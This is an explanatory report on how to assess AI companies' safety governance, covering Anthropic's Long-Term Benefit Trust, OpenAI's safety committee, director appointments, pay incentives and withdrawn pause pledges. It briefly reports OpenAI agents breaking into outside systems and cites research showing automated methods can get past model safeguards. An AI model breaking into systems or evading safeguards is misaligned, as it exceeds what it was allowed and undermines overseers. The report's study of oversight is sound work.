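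Even if the trust can elect a majority of the board, its choices may not be a majority of the directors at a meeting. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the IPO. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest, even though the trust was supposed to help oversee him.

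The trust can't stop a release itself. Anthropic explicitly states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

To block a launch, the trustees would first have to learn about it. The charter in force before the IPO entitled them to advance notice of certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares, neither of which is an ordinary product launch. The directors the trustees had elected would then have to agree to act, or the trustees would have to replace them with people who would. Finally, the board would have to order management to stop.

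All this could take weeks, whereas OpenAI's SSC could act with a single decision. But a trust that can replace most of the board can influence every part of the company, including who runs it and how much it spends on safety. Its power is better suited to correcting a slow decline in standards than to stopping a dangerous model that is about to be released.

Anthropic's board might act faster than the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026. An assessor should find out whether this committee can halt a release or only advise the full board.

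The same report describes a weakness in how the company nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts companies controlled by one holder or group. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have argued since the early days of Anthropic's trust that shareholders can override it. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the supermajority had to be or which shareholders might form one.

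An assessor who read only the charter could have wrongly concluded that shareholders had no way to override the trust. In the September 2026 version, loops found no override mechanism, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops infers that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and argues that Anthropic should publish it. Companies usually attach their main governance documents to a prospectus, so an assessor should now look for the agreement among the exhibits.

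When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that the arrangement was an experiment and needed a way to correct mistakes. It designed the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, reasoning that by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

Some way of overriding the trustees is easy to defend. Fortune compares these structures with the one at Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to an independent board that it could not easily remove. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic could also make an expensive mistake, or come to care about something unrelated to safety, and the company would have no remedy if nobody could overrule them.

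It is harder to establish whose agreement an override requires. In 2023, anyone seeking a supermajority would have had to persuade a number of separate investors. The Class F share may have made that easier. Suppose that changing the trust took 75% of all votes and that Class F counted in full. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 points, about half of the votes held by everyone else. The 75% figure is hypothetical, and Anthropic's rules for changing the trust may treat the founders' share differently, but a supermajority is much easier to reach when one group already holds half the votes.

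Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the founders could overrule the trust without support from outside the company, as long as their staff agreed. That is a real constraint, but at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

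The trust may matter more once the founders have gone. According to Libnanews, the process of ending the Class F share starts when the number of eligible founders has been below three for 90 days in a row, and the company takes the share back 450 days later. The founders' control could therefore last about a year and a half after most of them have left. If the trust's share still exists then, the trust will continue to choose most of the board.

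Ordinary shareholders would then elect the remaining directors. The Standard reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't support its mission gains control of the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is fairly weak because directors have wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so most of the people it is meant to protect can't sue.

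### Companies under a founder's control

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the board to examine is Alphabet's. Alphabet and Meta have both issued shares that carry ten votes each. These shares give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a combined majority of the votes at Alphabet, and give Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta.

Alphabet's directors could dismiss its chief executive if Page and Brin did not object, since neither founder holds that job. At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and board chair, and he could vote out any directors who tried to dismiss him.

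Other shareholders at such a company can raise concerns but cannot force a decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta spent years resisting activist shareholders who brought up children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

Courts can still limit how a founder changes the rules. The Legal 500 reports two challenges in Delaware, one to a reorganisation of Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control, and one to an attempt by the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to give themselves such control seven years after it went public. Anthropic added its founders' share before the public owned any stock, when fewer people could object.

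Elon Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public good, but dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Straits Times writes that the listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people.

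An assessor of xAI now has to ask what SpaceX's directors, who also oversee rockets and satellites, know about AI risk, and whether any of them could stop a release that Musk wanted. xAI's loss of its public-benefit status is a reminder to ask who can change the rules, since a public-benefit duty offers little lasting protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can remove it.

Founder control can sometimes help safety. A founder who can't be voted out may delay a product and accept the loss, while an ordinary chief executive might fear for their job. But readiness then depends heavily on one person's judgement, and the directors' credentials add little to the evidence.

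### What an average score hides

Scorecards usually combine such features into one number. Stelling and colleagues scored board-level oversight in companies' frameworks by giving equal weight to whether the board has a committee for overseeing risk and whether some further body also provides oversight. OpenAI scored 90% on the first and 0% on the second, while Anthropic scored 25% and 75%. The averages, 45% for OpenAI and 50% for Anthropic, make the companies look nearly the same.

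That order depends on the weights. If the committee counted for 54% of the total instead of 50%, OpenAI would be ahead, 48.6% to 48.0%. Nobody has precise enough evidence about AI companies to choose between those weights.

An average also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in the other. If one strong overseer is enough to stop a dangerous release, each company's higher score is the one that matters, and OpenAI leads by 90% to 75%. If safety requires both a committee and an outside body, because each catches what the other misses, the lower scores matter and Anthropic leads by 25% to 0%. An assessor should decide which of these three assumptions is closest to the truth before combining the scores, and should also publish them separately.

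Neither score measures power directly. A company could score well by describing in detail a committee that managers ignore, or score badly because its framework does not mention a powerful overseer.

The scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic's governance has changed since then. A framework that described its new safety and risk committee would probably score higher on the first criterion. Neither criterion covers the founders' new voting share, which may have changed who can overrule whom more than the committee did.

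## Recording appointments and reading what they show

When an AI company appoints a director, it usually publishes a flattering biography and a quotation from the chair. A year later, few outsiders remember whether the person had a vote, who chose them, or what else was happening at the company in the month of the appointment. An assessor who records these facts for every appointment can compare companies on the same questions and see patterns that no single announcement shows. Published ratings do not replace this record. For example, the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* describes the companies' governance structures but does not score individual appointments.

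The table is a completed record sheet for Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. Most entries come from the OpenAI Foundation's announcement.

| Entry | Paul Christiano |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 September 2026 |
| Body | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, and its SSC |
| Vote | Votes on the Foundation's board; observes the PBC's board without a vote |
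| Appointed by | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Relevant expertise | AI alignment; evaluation of frontier models for the US government |
| Financial interest | Not disclosed in the announcement |
| Past ties | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021; trustee of Anthropic's LTBT from 2023 to 2024 |
| Other posts | Senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); founder of the Alignment Research Center |
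| Date and reason of departure | None |

OpenAI did not mention Christiano's tie to Anthropic in its announcement. Anthropic named him one of the trust's first five trustees in 2023, and he left in April 2024 to join the government body that later became CAISI. A company's biography of a new director is therefore only a starting point.

Recording "not disclosed" is useful because the assessor then knows what to ask. Christiano spent four years at OpenAI, and people who leave AI companies often keep some of their shares, so an assessor should ask whether he has any.

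The last entry should record the stated reason for leaving separately from the person's next job, because "concluded their term" and "joined the company's management a week later" can both be true of the same departure.

### Appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic

This table gives the main entries for other recent appointments. A dash means no known departure.

| Person | Joined | Body | Chosen by | Background | Left |
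|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | OpenAI's board; SSC | OpenAI's board | Led the US National Security Agency | – |
| Zico Kolter | 8 August 2024 | OpenAI's board; SSC, which he now chairs | OpenAI's board | Research on AI safety and robustness | – |
| David Vélez | 21 July 2026 | Both OpenAI boards | OpenAI Foundation | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | – |
| Robin Vince | 21 July 2026 | Both OpenAI boards | OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive of the bank BNY | – |
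| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Anthropic's board | LTBT | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Possibly May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Anthropic's board | LTBT | Co-founder of Netflix | – |
| Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | Anthropic's board | Probably the LTBT | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Between February and October 2026 | Anthropic's board | Probably the LTBT | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | – |
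| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | LTBT | Existing trustees | Head of a national-security think tank | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | LTBT | Existing trustees | Former judge; law and international affairs | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | LTBT | Existing trustees | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | 21 October 2026 | LTBT | Existing trustees | Astrophysicist; former dean of science at Harvard | – |

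Four earlier trustees have also left. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Christiano left in April 2024. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, it also said that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, both trustees since the start, had finished their terms.

"Chosen by" can be hard to fill in because the people who decide may consult others. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some say in who oversees it. An assessor should record both who decided and who was consulted, and ask whether the company has ever objected to a candidate.

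Anthropic does not always say which body chose a director. It credited the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings, but when it announced Liddell's appointment, it said only that stockholders and the trust elect the board.

Departures can be even harder to trace, and an assessor may have to work them out by elimination. Anthropic had six directors when Liddell joined: Liddell, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Kreps, Hastings and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Narasimhan's arrival brought the board to seven, but by early October it was back to six, and one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The Standard's report on the October filing still lists Hastings as lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan as the members of the safety and risk committee. The Amodeis also remained, so either Kreps or Razavi had left. Kreps is more likely, because the empty seat belonged to the trust,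 and the trust probably chose Liddell and Narasimhan. The list of directors in the prospectus should show who left, as well as each director's shareholding.

A director's other current posts can matter as much as past ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* lists Kolter as chief expert at Bosch, the engineering company, and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, a startup specialising in AI safety and security. His university job means he doesn't depend on OpenAI for a living. But AI companies are likely customers for Gray Swan, so an assessor should find out whether OpenAI is one of them.

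An old sheet can also preserve a fact that later changes obscure. When Kolter joined the SSC in August 2024, its members included Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions until he left the committee the following month.

Meta, by comparison, added five directors in the first four months of 2025: Dana White, who runs a martial arts business; the investors John Elkann and Charlie Songhurst; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; and Dina Powell McCormick, a banker and former White House official. None of them was known for work on AI safety. Their expertise matters less than it would elsewhere, though, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company.

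### Three simple counts

An assessor with enough sheets can look for trends. One useful count is the number of voting seats held by people with expertise in AI safety or security, defined here as having done research on AI safety or run the defence of computer systems. At OpenAI, Kolter, Nakasone and Christiano qualify.

| Period | OpenAI Foundation's board | PBC's board |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July 2026 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
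| After Vélez and Vince joined | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| After Christiano joined | 3 of 11 (27%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Christiano's appointment raised the share of experts to only slightly above what it was before the two bankers joined. His appointment did not change the share of expert votes on the PBC's board, where he and Kolter are both observers.

The total of ten comes from 金融界's *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, so an assessor should check the number against OpenAI's own list. The table's figures also depend on the assumptions that the ten were the Foundation's directors, that all except Kolter voted on the PBC's board, and that nobody else joined or left.

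At Anthropic, none of the outside directors in the appointments table meets the definition. Dario Amodei does, since he worked on AI safety before he co-founded the company, but the board is supposed to oversee him. It is better to leave executives out of this count, because it is meant to measure how well a board could challenge them.

None of the four current trustees appears to qualify either. Fontaine knows national security, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, but neither built his reputation in AI safety or computer security. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation. Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have. The count supports thezvi's conclusion that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

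Another count is how long trustee seats stay vacant. The trust should have five members, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Between 21 January and 20 November 2026, it had two empty seats for 247 days and one for the other 56, if nobody has joined or left since Stubbs. That is 550 vacant seat-days out of 1,515, or 36%.

Vacancies concentrate power in the remaining trustees. If the trust decides by a majority of the trustees in office, any two trustees could have decided who held its seats on Anthropic's board for about eight months. But a careful search takes time, and a trust that filled every vacancy within a week would probably be choosing people it already knew. A long vacancy is a reason to ask how the search is going, but it isn't a sign of neglect by itself.

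The last count is the number of moves between the overseeing body and the company. One of the five people who have left Anthropic's trust, Cuéllar, went to work for the company. Similarly, Powell McCormick left Meta's board in December 2025 and became Meta's president the next month. Christiano moved the other way, from employee to overseer, but after a gap of five years.

An assessor should count employees who become overseers separately from overseers who become executives. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, but also knows where to look for problems. The move from overseer to executive is more worrying because the prospect of a job may have influenced the oversight.

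### Christiano's vote and his recusal

The OpenAI Foundation's announcement ends with a note that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. This recusal applies to his government post, and he can still take part in full on the Foundation's board and the SSC. The note is easy to misread as barring him from the board's discussions of OpenAI, which would make the appointment pointless.

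Still, the recusal means that CAISI can no longer use one of the field's best-known experts for any of its pre-release evaluations of frontier models, including those of other companies' models. The rule is sensible, since Christiano might otherwise learn rivals' secrets while sitting on OpenAI's board. But it makes part of the gain to OpenAI's oversight a loss to the public's evaluators. Cadena 3 adds that the recusal will not calm wider concerns about the AI industry's influence on policy.

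Christiano's lack of a vote on the PBC's board makes him more independent, though it may be a weakness on matters such as budgets and executive pay. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general two Foundation directors from outside the PBC's board. Kolter was one. Vélez and Vince did not count because they had joined both boards in July. Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the late-October deadline. If the PBC had made him a voting director, OpenAI would have had to find somebody else to meet its promise.

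On the Foundation's full board, he would have about one vote in eleven. He probably has more influence on the SSC, which is smaller and can halt a release. If the committee had five members, he would need to persuade only two of the others. An assessor should record the committee's size and voting rule, because a new member's influence depends on both.

On the day he joined, Christiano also put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective estimates, not the output of a model, but outsiders can still compare them with his later statements. If he later publishes a much lower figure, it will be worth asking what evidence changed his mind. If he resigns and explains why, his explanation could be more informative than his appointment.

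### A trustee takes a job at the company

Cuéllar's case is hard to interpret. When he became a trustee on 21 January 2026, he planned to step down in July as head of a think tank and return to Stanford University. Instead he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported the move on 4 August. He had served 195 days of a one-year term.

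The innocent explanation is plausible. Constantin describes a company dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls, so it obviously needed a senior diplomat. Cuéllar had worked in three presidential administrations and co-led California's working group on frontier AI. He did not try to hold both positions. He may also have more influence on Anthropic's behaviour as an executive than he had as one of four trustees.

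Even without equity, a trustee who is discussing a senior job at the company has a strong interest in staying on good terms with its managers. Unless the whole negotiation took place after this trustee stepped down, he had that interest while still a trustee.

According to Anthropic, the trust appointed Bernanke on 9 July, less than four weeks before the news of Cuéllar's move. If Cuéllar was already discussing the job, he may have helped choose a new overseer for his future employer, though there is no public evidence that he did. An assessor with access to the company should ask when the discussions began, whether he told the other trustees, and which decisions he took part in afterwards.

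The move may also affect the remaining trustees. Each now knows that a trusteeship can lead to an executive job, and might be slightly more reluctant to annoy the people who offer such jobs. Bernanke and Stubbs, at their stage of life, are perhaps less likely to want one. The effect would be larger on younger trustees, and would grow if a second trustee made the same move.

A waiting period would deal with most of this. US law generally prevents an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the firm's auditors leaves to become that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. The trust could bar trustees from working for Anthropic for a year after they step down, though some good candidates might then refuse to serve.

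Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar's exit left the trust with one vacancy, which was still open on 21 October. The trust had therefore gone eleven weeks without replacing him while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Why a company makes an appointment

Companies nearly always say an appointment prepares them for the future. An assessor should consider at least three other explanations and decide in advance which later facts would support each one.

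| Explanation | Later facts that would support it | Later facts that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for more capable models | The new member's committee gets staff and earlier access to test results; it delays or changes a release and gives reasons | A year later, the committee works exactly as before |
| Repair of the company's reputation after an incident | The company publicises the person's name but changes little else | The company also publishes what went wrong and changes its procedures |
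| A regulator's condition | The company appoints the minimum number of people, just before the deadline | It appoints more than the minimum, or keeps them after the condition ends |
| A coming stock listing | The person joins the audit committee and speaks mainly to investors | The person spends most of their time on safety, or the company adds safety experts after the listing |

The appointments of Vélez and Vince are the easiest to interpret. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with a possible listing in 2027, and their experience fits that explanation. But Vince could also have been chosen for his experience with risk. As 康 (2026) points out in *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*, he was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which could make him useful on the SSC. The committees he joins should show which kind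 of experience OpenAI wanted.

Several of Anthropic's appointments also fit the listing explanation. Liddell was finance chief of General Motors when it returned to the stock market in 2010. Bernanke became a trustee about a month after Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus, and Stubbs five days before the public filing. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, calls Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question. A famous economist may well reassure investors, but the trust had empty seats to fill anyway, and the dates alone can't show whether the listing affected the choices.

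Christiano's appointment fits three of the four explanations. The attorneys general's condition accounts for the date, the seat and his observer status, and the Foundation's announcement links the appointment to the commitments. But the condition only required someone who wasn't on the PBC's board, so OpenAI could have met it by appointing a retired banker. The condition does not explain why the company chose a prominent researcher who thinks the industry is on course for unacceptable risk.

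OpenAI could have appointed Paul Christiano to repair its reputation or to prepare for its next models. Its agents had broken into outside systems in July, and appointing a respected critic would help to restore confidence. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes the move partly as a signal to the outside world. But a company that was seriously worried about its next models would also want him. His effect on later releases should help to distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI wanted only his reputation, he will have little effect, and the SSC will say no more in public than before. According to Cadena 3, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents as of September. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted only Christiano's reputation, since a committee chair can be active in private.

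It would help to know when OpenAI first approached Christiano. Recruiting a director can take months, so a company that appoints one two months after an incident may have started recruiting before it. If the discussions started in May, the incident can't have been the original reason for the appointment.

Motives can also be mixed, and a poor motive does not make an appointment useless. A seat that exists because a regulator demanded it may be more secure than one a company created voluntarily, since the company can't abolish it without breaking a commitment. Christiano may use his position well even if some of the people who recruited him mainly wanted good publicity. Motive matters most for predicting what the company will do once the pressure is gone.

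### Expertise and independence

The people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for the companies that build them or with their employees. An assessor will therefore find very few directors with both deep expertise and no ties to these companies. Christiano, for example, was an OpenAI employee when he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Bernanke has no such history with Anthropic, but he has not spent his career studying how models fail.

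An assessor should record directors' expertise in the business separately from their expertise in what can go wrong. In the study of bank directors, boards with more financial experts took more risk before the 2008 crisis. Those directors were experts in the business, and their closest equivalent at an AI company is a successful technology executive. Christiano and Kolter are experts in what can go wrong, and Kolter's research team showed in 2023 that automated methods could get past the safeguards of existing models. The banking result doesn't tell us whether directors like them make a company more careful or less.

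How much independence and expertise a body needs depends on its job. Expertise probably deserves more weight for the SSC, because it has to judge technical evidence from the company's own staff. A member who can't tell a weak test from a strong one will have to trust the people who ran it, however independent that member is.

Anthropic's trust mainly chooses directors, which requires good judgement of people and freedom from pressure. For that task, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company is a bigger problem than one who lacks technical expertise, so Cuéllar's move is more concerning than the absence of a safety researcher. But the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, and that does require technical knowledge. An assessor should ask whether the trustees have their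 own technical advisers, because otherwise most of what they know about a model's dangers will come from the company that wants to release it.

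## Examining incentives and decisions that cost the company money

Even well-qualified overseers may have little effect if everyone below them loses money when a release is delayed. An assessor should work out what executives, staff and investors would each gain or lose from a month's delay, and look at what the company did when safety and profit conflicted.

### Who loses when a release slips

A company that lists its shares in the US has to disclose what it pays its top executives, first in its prospectus and then every year in a proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before they vote. The annual totals can mislead. Financial Express gives Anthropic's figures for 2025 as nearly $18 million for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $720,250 for the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. But in 2024 Rao had received options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. At the IPO price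 of $83, the gain on those options is about $1.1 billion. If he still held them all, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $116 million. The same fall would reduce the value of a single 2025 share award to Amodei by about $14 million, roughly twenty times his salary, and he owns other shares as a founder.

An award's conditions matter as well as its size. Amodei's 2025 share award vests (becomes his property) in stages over time, and only once the IPO registration has taken effect. Neither condition depends on safety. The IPO condition also gave him, and anyone else with the same terms, a personal reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing.

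The important dates for staff are those on which they can sell their shares. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days after Anthropic's IPO, and the founders can't for up to 365. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An engineer who wants to delay a major model in April 2027 may therefore be asking colleagues to accept a lower share price weeks before they can sell most of their stock. Employees who have pledged shares to charity have less at stake personally, though they may still want the charity to get as much as possible. Equity can also discourage people from criticizing a company after they leave, as when OpenAI tied it to non-disparagement terms.

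Investors can apply pressure without votes. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Private investors can also write deadlines into their contracts. SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI allowed it to cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. An assessor with access to such contracts should look for similar clauses that depend on a launch, a listing or a revenue target.

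Suppliers may be the strongest source of pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. That is about $190 million a day. thezvi notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity even if it goes unused. If a pause in training left a tenth of the year's capacity idle for two weeks, the company would waste about $270 million. Managers would probably use most of the chips for other work, so the real loss would be smaller.

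Anthropic also has the money to wait. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's IPO proceeds at about $79.4 billion. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments three times over. But Anthropic can pay the remaining $826 billion only if its revenue keeps growing fast, which probably requires a steady supply of better models.

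### Pay that depends on security

Microsoft has tried to change these incentives. In April 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, after hackers linked to China read officials' email. The next month the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Brad Smith, its president, then told a committee of the House of Representatives that from July, one third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus would be based on security.

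The sums were small compared with the leaders' total pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a lower bonus that year because of the security failures, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. Even if his whole bonus had depended on individual performance, a one-third weight on security would have tied only about 4% of his pay to security.

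An assessor who finds a similar link at an AI company should first calculate this percentage, then ask who judges the result and whether any executive has ever lost money because of it. The criterion also has to reward the right behaviour. Managers who lose part of their bonus for every incident they report will report fewer. Rewarding them for repairing known faults quickly, or for completing every required test before a release, would be safer.

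### Computing power for safety teams

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and they compete for it with the teams that build products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

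Leike made his complaint publicly under his own name, and it fits the anonymous accounts, although former staff may have grievances and OpenAI could have used computing power for safety work outside this team. OpenAI could have answered these claims with figures for what the team had received.

The pledge's wording would have made it hard to check anyway. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and doubled that every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the team would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get 1.3%. Many people who heard "20%" presumably thought the team would get a fifth of all the company's computing power.

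A useful answer from a company would state how much computing power safety work used last quarter, how much the whole company used, and what it counts as safety work. The definition matters because training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Insiders can check how long safety experiments wait in the queue and whether a product team can take back chips assigned to safety work before a launch.

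Assessors can track staffing in the same way. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company would have to direct its talent towards checking its systems even more than before. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Assessors can ask now how many employees work mainly on safety, and ask again in a year.

### Why costly decisions are stronger evidence

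Nearly every AI company claims to put safety first. Suppose an assessor is 30% confident that a company is ready. If 95% of ready companies and 90% of unready ones make that claim, hearing it should raise the assessor's confidence to only 31%. Giving up a profitable launch is stronger evidence, because a company that cares little about safety has an obvious reason not to do it. If ready companies are four times as likely as unready ones to make such a sacrifice, seeing one should raise the assessor's confidence from 30% to 63%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an assessor should spend more time on decisions that cost a company money than on its statements.

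Three tests help to establish how much a decision is worth as evidence.

1. What did it cost, compared with what the company would otherwise have done?
2. Did anyone force it?
3. Did it last?

Public calls for restraint usually don't cost the company money. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all of these calls apply only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company has promised to stop first, so a careless company could make the same offer at no risk.

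When a company complies with a government order, its compliance isn't evidence of how careful it is. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The suspension may have been expensive, but any company would have had to obey.

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is harder to judge. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman cited safety and alignment work and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. His explanation may be sincere, and staying private spares the company some pressure from shareholders. But *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) notes that he spoke as fears of an AI catastrophe were growing, which would have made it a poor time to sell shares anyway. The delay also cost OpenAI little,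 because the company is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026).

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon passes all three tests. The company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but the blacklisting that followed put much more business at risk. The government was pushing for the opposite decision, and Anthropic was still facing the consequences in August. The dispute is good evidence that the company will lose money over a principle, but much weaker evidence of readiness, which also requires knowing what its systems are doing. When journalists asked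 Amodei about the company's possible role in one US strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

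Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also said that some safeguards may require action by the whole industry. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reads this as an admission that Anthropic's safety depends partly on its rivals. The argument against stopping alone has some force, because if Anthropic stopped for six months and its rivals didn't, the world would face the same dangerous capabilities with one fewer safety-minded company at the frontier.

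The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic's change to its pledge and recommended reversing it. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges, and called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges by comparing the old and new documents.

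Here the tests apply in reverse, since Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause that could have cost it money later. Nothing forced it to do so except the competition it described. Anthropic gave up little by making the promise in 2023, when safeguards were comfortably ahead of the models. Withdrawing it in 2026, when the models were becoming dangerous, is more informative. The best defence is that a company should say when it no longer expects to keep a promise, because outsiders can plan better around an honest weak commitment than a false strong one. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos that spring, so it was still willing to limit some releases.

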